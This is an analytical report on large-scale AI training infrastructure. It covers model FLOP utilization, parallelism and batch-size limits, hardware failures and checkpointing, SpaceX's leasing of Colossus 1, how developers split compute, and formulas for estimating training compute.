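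The 11% and the 40% may not use the same method. The Information didn't say which number format the 11% refers to. If xAI compared its speed with the 8-bit peak of its H100s, the same speed would be 22% of the 16-bit peak, about the same as Beam's pretraining. xAI also had GB200s by then, so a single figure for the whole fleet would have to combine chips with different peaks.

It is also unclear whether the 11% figure describes one training run or everything xAI's chips were doing. The Information attributed low utilization partly to pauses while researchers study their results and decide what to try next. Such pauses would lower the average for a fleet, but not the MFU of a run in progress. If the 11% is a fleet average, the roughly 20% in Nvidia's internal review is a better comparison than 40%. If it describes a single large pretraining run in 16-bit numbers, it is very low, though ten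 of Nvidia's own H100 jobs, on 1,536 GPUs each, averaged 12%.

Nicolls's comment is good evidence that xAI's training was inefficient by the company's own standards. The 11% figure is too poorly defined to show how far xAI was behind its rivals, and it may no longer apply, since xAI was already trying to fix the problem.

### Why high utilization doesn't mean good training

MFU measures how fast the chips do a model's arithmetic, not how much the model learns from it. A run can have a high MFU even if it uses badly chosen data or the developer later abandons it.

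Developers sometimes have to choose between a design that runs fast and one that learns more from each operation. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) compares four training runs on 64 GPUs. The slowest had 69% of the MFU of the fastest, so it needed about 45% more chip time for the same training compute. At equal training compute, one model had the lowest prediction error for much of the run, and another narrowly overtook it near the end. The comparison changed at equal chip time.

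A model's design can matter much more than the MFU of its training run, as Llama 3 405B and DeepSeek-V3 show. Meta's run had a slightly higher MFU, 41% compared with 35–39% for DeepSeek's. Both companies trained on about 15 trillion tokens, but Llama 3 uses all of its 405 billion parameters for every token, so its pretraining took about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, eleven times as much as V3's. Patel and Nishball estimate that pretraining Llama 3 would cost $29.1 million even at the benchmark's 54% MFU, compared with about $5 million for V3. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 was still the strongest openly available base model of its time.

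## Why large systems are hard to use for one training run

Some of the lost speed is due to the system's size. Each added chip gives a run more computing power, but also more communication between chips, more waiting and more hardware failures. The share of a large system that one run can use depends on the network, the memory, the power supply and the model being trained.

### Splitting the model

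Data parallelism gives each group of chips a copy of the model and different text to process. Pipeline parallelism puts successive layers on different chips. Tensor parallelism splits the calculations within each layer across several chips.

Tensor parallelism exchanges data most often, so it needs the fastest links. These links join only the eight GPUs of one server in an H100 system, but 72 GPUs in a GB200 rack. According to *100,000 H100 Clusters* (Patel and Nishball, 2024), developers with H100s usually use tensor parallelism within a server and pipeline parallelism between servers on the same "island" of the network. They use data parallelism, which exchanges the least data, between islands.

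Networks have islands because connecting every chip to every other at full speed would cost too much. Meta trained Llama 3 405B on a 24,000-GPU cluster with eight islands of 3,072 GPUs. The links between islands had a seventh of the capacity of the links within them. Longer links also cost more. Patel and Nishball report that optical parts that reach 500 meters to 2 kilometers can cost 2.5 times as much as parts that reach 50 meters, and that parts for longer distances cost more than ten times as much.

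Memory determines how many chips one copy of the model needs. Patel and Nishball estimate that training GPT-4, which has 1.8 trillion parameters, takes up to 10.8 terabytes of memory to store the parameters and the running averages that guide each update. At that size, one copy would fill the memory of 135 H100s, and intermediate results would need more. A copy fits on fewer chips if each has more memory, so less data has to be sent over slow links.

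Larger groups of fast-linked chips also speed up training. *Sparing Strategies to Minimize Reliability Impact on Large Training Jobs* (Quirk, Lennie and Ardestani, 2026), a paper by Meta engineers, models a cluster of about 74,000 GPUs. It estimates that training is about 16% faster with 72-GPU groups than with 18-GPU groups, before accounting for any difference in failures. Two clusters with the same chips and peak speed can therefore train at noticeably different speeds.

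### Why more chips can mean too large a batch

A batch is the text that a model processes in one training step. The simplest way to use more chips is data parallelism, in which copies of the model each process a different part of the batch. Adding copies therefore requires either a larger batch or less text per copy.

In the main stage of Llama 3 405B's pretraining, one copy of the model occupied 128 H100s. The layers were divided into 16 pipeline stages, with eight GPUs sharing each layer. The full 16,384 GPUs therefore held 128 copies. Each copy processed 16 passages of 8,192 tokens per step, so the batch across all copies was 16.8 million tokens.

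Suppose Meta had wanted to use eight times as many H100s in the same arrangement. With the batch unchanged, each of the 1,024 copies would get only two passages per step. That is too few to keep a 16-stage pipeline busy, because the last stage has to wait for the first passage to reach it, and the early stages then run out of work before the step ends. Developers reduce this idle time by giving each chip several thin slices of the model instead of one thick one. The idle time is then roughly:

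idle time ÷ working time = (stages − 1) ÷ (slices per chip × passages per copy)

The table assumes eight slices per chip.

| GPUs | Copies | Passages per copy | Batch (tokens) | Idle time ÷ working time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 64 | 32 | 16.8 million | 6% |
| 16,384 | 128 | 16 | 16.8 million | 12% |
| 131,072 | 1,024 | 2 | 16.8 million | 94% |
| 131,072 | 1,024 | 16 | 134 million | 12% |

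Meta used the arrangements in the first two rows. Its MFU fell from 43% on 8,192 GPUs to 41% on 16,384, which is close to the drop the formula predicts. With the arrangement in the third row, the chips would be idle for nearly half of each step.

A larger batch, as in the last row, keeps the chips busy but makes each token less useful. The gradient from a batch is only an estimate of the best direction in which to change the parameters. More text makes the estimate more accurate, but once it is accurate enough, further text adds little, and the model still gets only one update. A common approximation is:

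text needed for a given quality = minimum × (1 + batch size ÷ critical batch size)

The critical batch size is the batch size at which training takes twice the minimum amount of text. It differs between models and usually rises during training. If it were 16.8 million tokens, training with a batch of 134 million tokens would take nine times the minimum. Compared with a run at the critical batch size, this run would have eight times as many chips but need 4.5 times as much text, so it would finish only 1.8 times as fast. It would also use 4.5 times as much compute to train a model that was no better.

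Developers can avoid this problem if each copy of the model can use more chips efficiently. In GB200 racks, 64 GPUs could share each layer instead of eight, so 131,072 GPUs would again hold only 128 copies, and the batch could stay at 16.8 million tokens. But each chip would then do less arithmetic for every message it sends, so this works best when the layers are very large. A very large system therefore suits a very large model, and a company can't simply use ten times as many chips to finish training a small model sooner.

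### Slow chips

In synchronous training, all the chips have to wait for the slowest one. If one server in a 16,384-GPU run is 10% slower than the others, the run loses the equivalent of about 1,600 GPUs' work. Meta (2024) uses "extremely damaging" to describe machines that are slightly slow or have minor faults or network trouble.

Chips of the same type do not always run at the same speed. Heat makes a chip lower its clock speed, and Tom's Hardware reports that midday temperatures changed the speed of Meta's Llama 3 run by 1–2%. A software update can also slow a whole fleet of chips. In *Even the fastest AI clusters can be held back* (2026), Vinayak Vashishtha, an engineer who manages updates for AI clusters, describes an update that lowered each chip's power limit to keep racks within their power budget. Vashishtha reports that every component passed its tests, but a standard training benchmark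 took 5% longer per step after the update.

The speed gap is much wider between chip generations. A GB200 GPU has about 2.5 times the peak speed of an H100, so if both get the same amount of work, the GB200 could spend about 60% of each step waiting for the H100. Developers can give the faster chips more work, but uneven shares are hard to balance. They can also run a separate job on each generation, which makes each run smaller.

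### Failures and restarts

When a training run uses thousands of chips, failures are frequent even if each chip is very reliable. Hoffman and Smith (2026) write in *Operating Tens of Thousands of GPUs on Hyperscalers* that a failure rate of 0.01% guarantees a failure every day at more than 10,000 GPUs.

Meta published an unusually complete record of interruptions to Llama 3's training. During 54 days of pretraining on 16,384 H100s, the job stopped 466 times. TweakTown reports that Meta planned 47 of these stops, mostly for maintenance, and that 419 were unexpected, including 148 caused by faulty GPUs and 72 by GPU memory. Vashishtha reports that about 78% of the unexpected stops had a confirmed or suspected hardware cause, whereas Meta (2025) attributes over 66% of interruptions to hardware. Despite an unexpected stop about every three hours, the run spent more than 90% of its time training.

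The record works out at one interruption per 46,000 GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one GPU running for an hour. If failures are independent, the expected time between them shrinks in proportion to the number of chips:

time between interruptions = GPU-hours per interruption ÷ number of GPUs

Meta has published newer data for Prometheus, the Ohio supercomputer on which it trained its Muse models. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani et al., 2026) reports about 47,000 GPU-hours between interruptions in the runs for Muse Wonder, Meta's new leading models. Firmware fixes and other changes later raised this to more than 54,000. Meta is aiming for 100,000, according to *Десятки тысяч ускорителей NVIDIA простаивают в суперкластере Meta, ожидая отказа рабочих чипов* (ServerNews, 2026), a Russian report based on an article in The Register.

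| GPUs in the job | At Llama 3's rate | At Prometheus's latest rate | At Meta's target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 44 hours | 53 hours | 98 hours |
| 16,384 | 2.8 hours | 3.3 hours | 6.1 hours |
| 100,000 | 27 minutes | 32 minutes | 1 hour |
| 1,000,000 | 2.7 minutes | 3.2 minutes | 6 minutes |

Per GPU, the Muse Wonder runs were hardly more reliable than Llama 3's two years earlier. But each newer GPU can do about 2.5 times as much arithmetic per hour, so Meta now gets considerably more work done between interruptions.

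Actual failure rates vary widely, so the table is only a guide. Nebius' *Fault-tolerant training* quotes figures from Meta's research clusters, which used older A100 chips. Jobs on 1,024 GPUs in those clusters ran for an average of 7.9 hours before a failure, less than a fifth of what Llama 3's rate implies. The quoted average is 1.8 hours for 16,384 GPUs and 14 minutes for 131,072. The last figure must be a projection, because the clusters had only about 24,000 GPUs in total.

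New systems can also be interrupted much more often at first. ServerNews reports that Prometheus initially had about 1,000 interruptions a day for every 8,000 GPUs, and that Meta cut this to about 11 over the following year. Eleven a day is about one interruption per 17,500 GPU-hours, a third of the latest figure from Lee and colleagues, so the two figures probably cover different periods or different kinds of interruption. Newly installed chips may be of little use for a large run until engineers have found the bad links and faulty parts.

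### What each failure costs

A failure costs more than the time it takes to replace a chip. Developers regularly save the state of the model in a checkpoint. When a job stops, it returns to the last checkpoint and repeats everything since then. The share of time lost is roughly:

share lost = (half the time between checkpoints + time to restart) ÷ time between failures

Vashishtha gives the example of a job that fails every three hours and saves a checkpoint every 30 minutes. After each failure, the job has to repeat 15 minutes of work on average, and it takes another 15 minutes to find the fault, replace the machine and restart. The job therefore loses a sixth of its time. With the same procedures, a job on 100,000 GPUs that failed every 27 minutes would make almost no progress.

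In 2024, Patel and Nishball calculated that a new cluster with 100,000 GPUs would have its first network link failure after about 26 minutes, even if each link lasted five years on average. In their example, each training step took two seconds and the job saved a checkpoint every 100 steps, so a failure just before the next checkpoint would waste 229 GPU-days of work. If a replacement server could instead copy the current parameters from the memory of other GPUs, the loss would drop to about four GPU-days. Patel and Nishball said most leading laboratories had already adopted this method.

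Meta also keeps spare GPUs running in Prometheus. ServerNews reports that each fast-linked group of 72 GPUs uses only 64 at a time and keeps the other eight in reserve to replace any that fail. Reflection used the same split for Beam. Data parallelism also limits the damage from a fault, which stops only one copy of the model while the others continue.

Spare GPUs make the results harder to compare. Lee and colleagues report goodput, or productive time, of more than 85% for Muse Wonder's pretraining and more than 90% for its reinforcement learning. If 8 of every 72 GPUs are idle, goodput across all 72 can't exceed 89%, so the figure for reinforcement learning almost certainly leaves out the spares. With the spares included, 85% goodput in pretraining becomes about 76%. A run with 40% MFU in steady training would then get about 30% of the peak speed of the installed chips.

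Quirk and colleagues count spares as a loss and get a lower figure. Their model uses Meta's failure rates, a checkpoint every 250 seconds and a six-minute restart. On those assumptions, some part of a 74,000-GPU job fails about every half hour, and the job loses about nine minutes each time. Only 66–69% of the cluster's GPU time goes to productive work, depending on how the spares are arranged.

Adding more spares can still help. When eight GPUs in a rack are idle, the other 64 can use some of their power and run about 3% faster. This speedup made 64 working GPUs per rack the best arrangement that Quirk and colleagues tested, about 2% better than using all 72 and keeping whole racks in reserve.

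Lee and colleagues write that Prometheus will eventually have roughly a million GPUs "all functioning in lockstep". At the latest failure rate, a GPU would fail and interrupt its job about every three minutes. A single run of that size could not restart after every failure, so it would have to continue while some of its hardware was broken.

### Power swings

Synchronized chips also raise and lower their power use together, because they draw much more power while calculating than while waiting for data or a checkpoint. Tom's Hardware reports that power use at Meta's data center sometimes swung by tens of megawatts during the Llama 3 run. At about 1.45 kilowatts of IT power per H100, the whole run needed about 24 megawatts, so a ten-megawatt swing would be about 40% of its power.

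Swings like these can strain the grid, generators and the site's own electrical equipment. ServerNews mentions surges at Prometheus when tens of thousands of GPUs start or stop a job together. Operators can smooth the load with batteries. They can also limit the chips' power, which slows training, or have idle chips run pointless calculations, which wastes electricity. So a site with enough power for all its chips on average may still be unable to run them all at full speed on one job.

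### Colossus 1

SpaceX seems to have had several of these problems at Colossus 1 in Memphis. In May 2026 it agreed to lease the whole site to Anthropic, a direct competitor. Many people asked why a company trying to catch up with the leading developers would give up so many chips.

Bloomberg reported on June 12 that SpaceX had planned to train its most advanced models on three campuses at once (Ludlow, 2026, *SpaceX Rented Out Computing After Own Teams Had Trouble Using It*). People familiar with the matter said that the company ran into delays when it connected Colossus 1 to the two other campuses, more than 10 miles away, and that its aging network made the delays worse. The chips were also a problem because Colossus 1 had a mix of H100-generation chips, newer Blackwell chips such as the GB200, and some older ones, while the other campuses were built more uniformly around Blackwell. SpaceX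 decided that Colossus 1 was worth more as a rental than as part of the joint system.

SpaceX has not publicly confirmed or denied this account, and it did not respond to Bloomberg's request for comment. Its finance chief, Bret Johnsen, had said the company was not giving up on its own AI services, and Musk had said it might need the capacity back "if compute gets super tight". Neither remark was about the technical problems. Fortune (2026) describes the rented capacity only as unused, which is compatible with Bloomberg's report because chips that are hard to use are likely to be idle.

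Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, goes further than Bloomberg's sources and says SpaceX leased the site because it could not make it work for its own models, not because it had spare capacity. But the specific problems in Bloomberg's report mostly concern the connection with the other campuses, and they don't show that Colossus 1 was unable to train a model on its own.

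In May, before Bloomberg's report, analysts at Mirae Asset Securities blamed the mix of chips in Colossus 1. According to their analysis, described in Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design*, the system had about 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 20,000 GB200s, and the GB200s had to wait for the slower chips. Tom's Hardware linked this to the 11% utilization reported for xAI.

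This can explain only a small part of such a low figure. H100s and H200s have the same peak speed, so only the GB200s would have to wait. By Mirae's count, the site has about 250,000 H100e. If every GPU did the same amount of work at the speed of an H100, the site would perform like one with 220,000 H100s, a loss of about 12%. SpaceX could also have left the GB200s out of the run. The 11% was also reported for a fleet of about 500,000 GPUs, more than twice as many as Colossus 1 has.

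Mixed chips would have been a much bigger problem in the joint system. In June, Colossus 2 alone had about 440,000 Blackwell GPUs, equivalent to 1.1 million H100s. If SpaceX had added the 200,000 H100s and H200s from Colossus 1 and given every GPU the same amount of work, all 640,000 would have run at the speed of an H100, making the larger system over 40% slower than Colossus 2 by itself. Engineers would give the older chips less work, but they would need to balance it carefully to gain anything from adding them.

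The distance alone was probably not the main obstacle. Light takes about 0.08 milliseconds to travel 10 miles through optical fiber, while a training step often takes several seconds, and other companies have trained models over greater distances. Old switches, too little capacity or congestion on the links could cause much longer delays, but Bloomberg's sources did not say how much each problem contributed.

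### Training across several sites

Google trained the first version of Gemini across several data centers in 2023. It grouped its TPUs into "superpods" of 4,096 chips, using tensor and pipeline parallelism within each superpod and data parallelism across them. Google reported that its network was fast enough for the usual synchronous training. OpenAI has since confirmed that it trained GPT-4.5 on several clusters.

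Data parallelism makes it possible to train a model across distant sites because the sites need to exchange gradients only once per step. According to Patel and Nishball, developers reduce this traffic by having the chips at each site add up their gradients before the sites exchange the totals. Each site then distributes the result among its chips. Tensor parallelism between distant sites would be impractical because the sites would have to exchange results for every passage several times in each of the model's layers.

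The amount of data exchanged depends mainly on the size of the model. For Llama 3 405B, a full set of gradients at four bytes per parameter takes up 1.6 terabytes. Sending it in one second of a roughly six-second training step requires 13 terabits per second in each direction. That is about 3% of the 400 terabits per second Microsoft reports for the network between its AI data centers. Sending the gradients of a 4-trillion-parameter model in half a second would require 256 terabits per second, nearly two-thirds of that capacity.

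Meta has built connections with far more capacity. Meta (2026) says that the network layer it uses to join data centers and regions can carry 16–48 petabits (16,000–48,000 terabits) per second between two regions. But the links from a building to this layer typically have less than a quarter of the capacity of the links inside the building. Longer cables also need switches with more memory to hold data that arrives faster than the switches can send it on.

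With this equipment, Meta joined 129,000 H100s in five data centers into one cluster within months, according to Techstrong.it. Prometheus is less uniform, with weatherproof tents, rented facilities and ordinary data center buildings, according to Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus*. Lee and colleagues say that all of them work as a single machine, although Prometheus already mixes GB200s with newer chips. Mixed hardware and separate buildings therefore don't make problems like Colossus 1's unavoidable.

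More companies have reason to spread training across several sites because it's difficult to find enough power in one place. Shilov reports in *Power and cooling limits push 100,000+ accelerator AI clusters* (2026) that Google, Cisco and Marvell are working on networks that connect sites in different regions. Meta plans gigawatt systems with millions of GPUs across several regions, according to Fierce Network's *To Meta, data centers are the new consumer electronics*.

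Reinforcement learning is even easier to spread across sites. The chips that generate the model's attempts (about four-fifths of the GPUs in Beam's case) need new parameters only occasionally, and they send back mostly text and scores. They don't have to exchange gradients with one another, so a company can put them at a different site from the chips that update the model.

The size of a company's largest site is therefore no longer a firm upper limit on its largest training run. Under Epoch AI's 10-kilometer rule of thumb, the three campuses that SpaceX wanted to combine would not count as a single data center. But adding up a company's sites would usually overestimate what one run can use. A run can span two sites only if the company has installed enough network capacity between them, and outsiders can't tell whether it has from the size of each site.

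## How companies divide their computing capacity

A company rarely uses all its chips for one training run, even when the chips could work together. It may rent some to competitors, use others to serve customers, and run experiments on much of the rest. Some developers train mainly on chips that belong to other companies. Estimating the size of a company's largest run from the number of chips it owns can therefore give a figure that is too high or too low.

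### Owners and users

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, owns little of the hardware it uses. It spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). Its computing bill for the same six months was $8.9 billion, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). Anthropic rents mainly from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and since May also from SpaceX, all of which also sell their own AI products.

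SpaceX, by contrast, has far more computing capacity than its own AI division, SpaceXAI, uses. Epoch AI names Anthropic, Cursor and SpaceXAI as users of Colossus 2. *xAI's Colossus Cluster*, by Measured AI, also lists Reflection AI and the US military, which runs classified work there. It can also be hard to say who owns the chips. The investment firm Valor Equity Partners raised a $5.4 billion fund to buy GB200s and lease them to xAI, but SpaceX keeps those chips on its own books.

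Securities filings give many of the lease terms. The table combines Measured AI's account with *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), which compares the two companies' filings.

| Customer | Capacity | Payment | Earliest exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June terms | About 325,000 GPUs at Colossus 1 and 2 | $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 | 90 days' notice after three months |
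| Anthropic, October terms | More capacity, with full delivery expected in December 2026 | About $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, up to $120.5 billion in total | 90 days' notice, from January 2027 under one agreement and March 2027 under another |
| Google | About 110,000 GPUs from October 2026 | $920 million a month until June 2029 | 90 days' notice after December 2026 |
| Reflection AI | GB300s at Colossus 2 | $150 million a month through 2029 | 90 days' notice after three months |
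| Cursor | Part of Colossus 2 | Data and intellectual property instead of cash | SpaceX has since bought Cursor |

The notice periods are short, so the division of the site could change within months. Musk wrote in May that SpaceX, not Anthropic, had asked for the short term. SpaceX told the US securities regulator that it could easily find other customers for the capacity, or use it for its own models, if Anthropic left.

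The leases also allow a rough estimate of how much of Colossus 2 is left for SpaceX. Colossus 1 has about 230,000 GPUs, all leased to Anthropic, so the June agreement must have included about 95,000 at Colossus 2. Google pays about $8,400 a month per GPU. At that price, Reflection would have about 18,000 GPUs, and the extra $1.85 billion a month in Anthropic's October terms would cover about 221,000. The next table assumes that all of these are Blackwell chips at Colossus 2, each equal to about 2.5 H100s.

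| Part of Colossus 2 | GPUs | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June terms | 95,000 | 240,000 |
| Google | 110,000 | 278,000 |
| Reflection AI | 18,000 | 45,000 |
| Anthropic, added in October | 221,000 | 559,000 |
| Left for SpaceXAI, Cursor and the military | | 353,000 |
| Whole site, late November | | 1,475,000 |

On these assumptions, SpaceX's own teams and the military would share less than a quarter of the largest AI data center in the world. Without the October addition, they would have about 910,000 H100e, or 62%. The true figure could lie outside this range, because Anthropic may pay a different price and SpaceX may supply some of the chips from buildings Epoch AI has not yet counted. For mid-2026, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts SpaceXAI's share of the two Colossus sites at about 1.1 million H100e. That estimate is probably 240,000 H100e too high, because it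 subtracts Colossus 1 but not the capacity Anthropic was renting at Colossus 2.

Payments confirm that Anthropic rents a very large amount of computing capacity from SpaceX. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that one unnamed customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, paid SpaceX about $5.03 billion in the third quarter. Sacra puts Anthropic's computing and infrastructure expense for that quarter at $9.86 billion, so about half of it seems to have gone to SpaceX. Anthropic blamed its lower margin mainly on $5 billion of expensive short-term computing, which is probably the same money. Because this computing was expensive, SpaceX probably supplied less than half of Anthropic's chips.

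The tenants also use the site for different kinds of work. SpaceX's prospectus, which Willison quotes, says the company was training its Grok 5 model at Colossus 2 when the Anthropic lease began. Anthropic planned to use its rented chips mainly to run Claude for subscribers, according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*. An estimate that assigned the whole site to Grok 5 would have included chips used to serve Anthropic's customers.

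### How much computing each developer has

Comparing developers requires knowing how much computing capacity each can use, whoever owns it. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) estimates this for five American developers. The newest figures are for the end of 2025, and the ranges are 90% intervals.

| Developer | End of 2024 (H100e) | End of 2025 (H100e) | Range for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 384,000 | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
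| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 203,000 | 635,000 | 587,000–787,000 |

The estimated ranges for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that either could have had more computing capacity. The estimates count the chips available to each developer, including any that were idle.

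The estimate for OpenAI starts from the company's statement that it had 1.9 gigawatts of data center capacity at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI thinks most likely means IT power. Epoch AI divides that power among generations of Nvidia chips in proportion to Nvidia's sales, then converts the chips to H100e. In May, its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) had used the same method to estimate a total of about 1.7 million H100e. As a check, Epoch AI also divided OpenAI's reported cloud spending by typical rental prices and got 1.64 million. The two methods agreed less well for the end of 2024, when the spending method gave 506,000 and the power method gave 384,000.

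The evidence for Anthropic is weaker, because its 1.4 gigawatts come from a memo that OpenAI wrote for its own investors. OpenAI had a reason to understate a rival's capacity, but the figure could also be too high. Epoch AI allows for a range of 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts. The memo's figure is about three-quarters of OpenAI's power, while Anthropic's reported cloud spending in 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's. The difference may be because Anthropic added most of its capacity late in the year, or paid less for Amazon's and Google's chips than OpenAI paid for Nvidia's. Anthropic's main site, Amazon's New Carlisle campus, supports a high figure. Epoch AI estimates that the campus alone had 470,000 H100e at the time, and presumes that Anthropic was its only or main user.

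For Google and Meta, the analysts had to work down from what the parent company owns. Google's calculation is:

4.98 million H100e owned × 69% operational × 46% for DeepMind = 1.58 million H100e

Google's AI lab, DeepMind, could thus use about a third of Google's chips. Google has said that around half of its machine learning capacity goes to its cloud business, which rents chips to other companies but also runs Gemini for business customers. The 46% estimate therefore depends on guesses about DeepMind's share of each half, and Epoch AI gives a range of 32–67%. SemiAnalysis puts DeepMind's training alone at about 40% of Google's capacity. Epoch AI finds this hard to reconcile with the cloud figure, because the two together, plus the computing that runs Gemini for consumers, could leave nothing for Google's other internal uses.

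Outside its AI lab, Meta's largest use of chips is for the models that choose posts and advertisements on its social networks. Epoch AI assumes the lab gets about 52% of Meta's working chips, with a range of 33–81%, and calls this estimate "pretty rough". The estimate for SpaceXAI is the most certain of the five because the company has disclosed chip counts and did not rent out any of Colossus until 2026.

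Cloud companies also run other developers' models on their own sites, and it is debatable whether that computing should count as the developers'. Microsoft may have served OpenAI's models with capacity equal to up to a quarter of OpenAI's own. Epoch AI leaves this out of OpenAI's total, partly because OpenAI may not be able to move those chips to research. It does include such capacity in Anthropic's total, where it makes up roughly 10%, because Anthropic pays for it.

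All five estimates predate the SpaceX leases. Anthropic's third-quarter expense of $9.86 billion gives a rough idea of how much its capacity has grown since then. The June lease works out to about $3.30 per H100e-hour, and $2 is a plausible price for older contracts. At prices in that range, the expense would cover 1.4 to 2.2 million H100e for the quarter. This estimate is probably somewhat high, because the expense includes infrastructure as well as chips.

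It would be hard to use all of that capacity for one model. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes software that Anthropic built to assign its work among Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD chips at different cloud companies. Such a system is better suited to many separate jobs than to one synchronized training run.

### Customers and research

Developers divide their computing between serving customers and research. In 2025, OpenAI spent about $8 billion on computing for research and development, roughly half of its computing budget. Epoch AI estimates that this corresponded to about 900,000 H100e at the end of the year. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent $4.1 billion training models that year and $2.7 billion running them. Epoch AI calculated the second amount from a reported gross margin.

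Anthropic has since disclosed a split for the first half of 2026. Downing reports that most of the $8.9 billion went to research and development and less than a third to serving customers. That customer share is smaller than the 40% estimated for 2025 from press reports, despite the company's rapid growth in sales. But the decline is uncertain, because Anthropic's accounting may differ from the estimate's.

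Research computing includes much more than training released models. Developers test ideas on small models before they risk an expensive run, and they use existing models to generate synthetic data, which is text for training other models. They also train some large models that they never release, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, the largest run Meta disclosed in 2025. Meta trained it on 32,000 H100s, about a third as many as in the 100,000-chip cluster it had built and said was for its leading models.

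### Final training runs as a share of research

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates how much research computing goes to the runs that produce released models. It compares OpenAI with two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their research spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026.

| Company | Period of spending | Research computing | Share for final training runs |
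|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

Companies pay for training before they release a model, so Denain and Wu matched each Chinese developer's spending with the models it released over a period that began and ended three months later. They took the training compute of those models from Epoch AI's database, or estimated it where the developer had published too little, and converted it to dollars:

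cost = training compute ÷ (peak speed per chip × MFU × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

For most models they used the H800's 16-bit peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. They did not know the MFU or the hourly price, so they ran 50,000 simulations, drawing the pretraining MFU mostly from 15–35% and the price mostly from $1.50–$3.00. A model with 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute would cost $1.2 million at 35% MFU and $1.50 an hour, but $5.6 million at 15% and $3.00.

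MiniMax's higher share also depends heavily on one product. Denain and Wu's estimate for its video model Hailuo 02 ranges from $5 million to $51 million, with a median of $18 million, while 22.6% of MiniMax's research computing is only about $32 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to 12.2%, with a 90% interval of 6.4–23.5%. That figure is too low for MiniMax's other models, because the total still includes research spending on Hailuo. Z.ai's share may be too high, because its disclosed spending covers computing from outside suppliers but not the hardware it owns.

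Companies that lag behind the leaders might need fewer experiments because they can copy tested methods, so they could put a larger share of their research computing into final runs. MiniMax fits this pattern but Z.ai does not, and three companies are too few to show whether it holds generally. Observers therefore have no standard percentage to apply to other developers.

The study also measures spending rather than FLOP. Final runs usually keep chips busier than experiments do, so their share of FLOP is likely to be higher than their share of spending. If final runs took 10% of the spending at 35% MFU, and all other research took 90% at 15%, final runs would account for about 21% of the FLOP.

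A training run that accounts for a small share of a year's spending can still occupy a large share of the chips for a few months. A run that used 10% of a year's research computing in three months would occupy 40% of the research chips during that time. With the 900,000 H100e that OpenAI had for research at the end of 2025, that would be 360,000 H100e, or about a fifth of its total. This estimate could be too high, since OpenAI's 9.6% covers the final runs of several models. It also assumes that OpenAI's 2024 spending pattern still applied a year later.

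Denain and Wu hoped that stock market listings by OpenAI, SpaceX and Anthropic would make more such estimates possible. Anthropic's filing now includes its research spending. To repeat the calculation, an analyst would also need the training compute of each Claude model, which outsiders have to estimate.

### Training that looks like inference

Reinforcement learning makes all these divisions harder to interpret, because most of the chips in a run may be generating attempts at tasks, as they were for Beam. This is inference, the same kind of work as answering customers, and a company can move a chip from one job to the other without changing the hardware. Cursor, for example, used Colossus 2 for reinforcement learning on its Composer model, according to Measured AI. Much of that computing was probably inference, although its purpose was training.

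Companies classify costs by the purpose of the work, so they would normally record the cost of these attempts as research. Anthropic said that less than a third of its computing spending served customers, but that doesn't mean the rest paid for forward and backward passes. Research spending can also include the cost of running a model to generate synthetic data.

Reinforcement learning also adds to the uncertainty in Denain and Wu's results. They assume a lower MFU for it than for pretraining, but give two different ranges, 5–20% in the main text and 1–10% in the appendix. The midpoints (on a logarithmic scale) are about 10% and 3%, so the same amount of reinforcement learning would cost roughly three times as much under the appendix's assumption. If a model relies heavily on reinforcement learning, this difference could substantially change the estimated share of research spending.

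## Calculating training compute from system size

Outsiders can estimate a model's training compute from the chips used and how long they ran, or from the size of the model and the amount of text it processed. If a developer publishes enough for both methods, outsiders can check one estimate against the other. Leading developers rarely publish that much, so the size of a supercomputer may be the best evidence available.

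### Two formulas

From the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × seconds × MFU

From the model:

training compute = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The hardware formula works even if the developer gives only the total chip time. OpenAI said its image model iGPT-L took roughly 2,500 V100-days to train (one V100-day is a day of work by one Nvidia V100 chip). Epoch AI's *Estimation*, a guide to its database of AI models, multiplies this by 86,400 seconds per day, the chip's 16-bit peak of 1.25 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and an assumed MFU of 30%. The result is 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP. Both the number format and the MFU are guesses, so Epoch AI prefers the model formula when it has the inputs.

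The 6 in the model formula comes from three calculations, each with two operations per parameter. *TESSERA v2* (2026), a paper on models of satellite data, sets them out for an ordinary layer. In the forward pass, the chips multiply each parameter by an input and add the product to a running sum. The backward pass takes two more calculations of the same size. One finds how the error depends on the layer's inputs, so that the chips can continue to the previous layer. The other finds how the error depends on the parameters, so that the chips can update them. The update itself adds little compute, because it happens only once per batch of millions of tokens.

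### When six is the wrong number

The rule overestimates training compute if someone uses all of a model's parameters instead of only the active ones. For DeepSeek-V3, the result would be 18 times too high.

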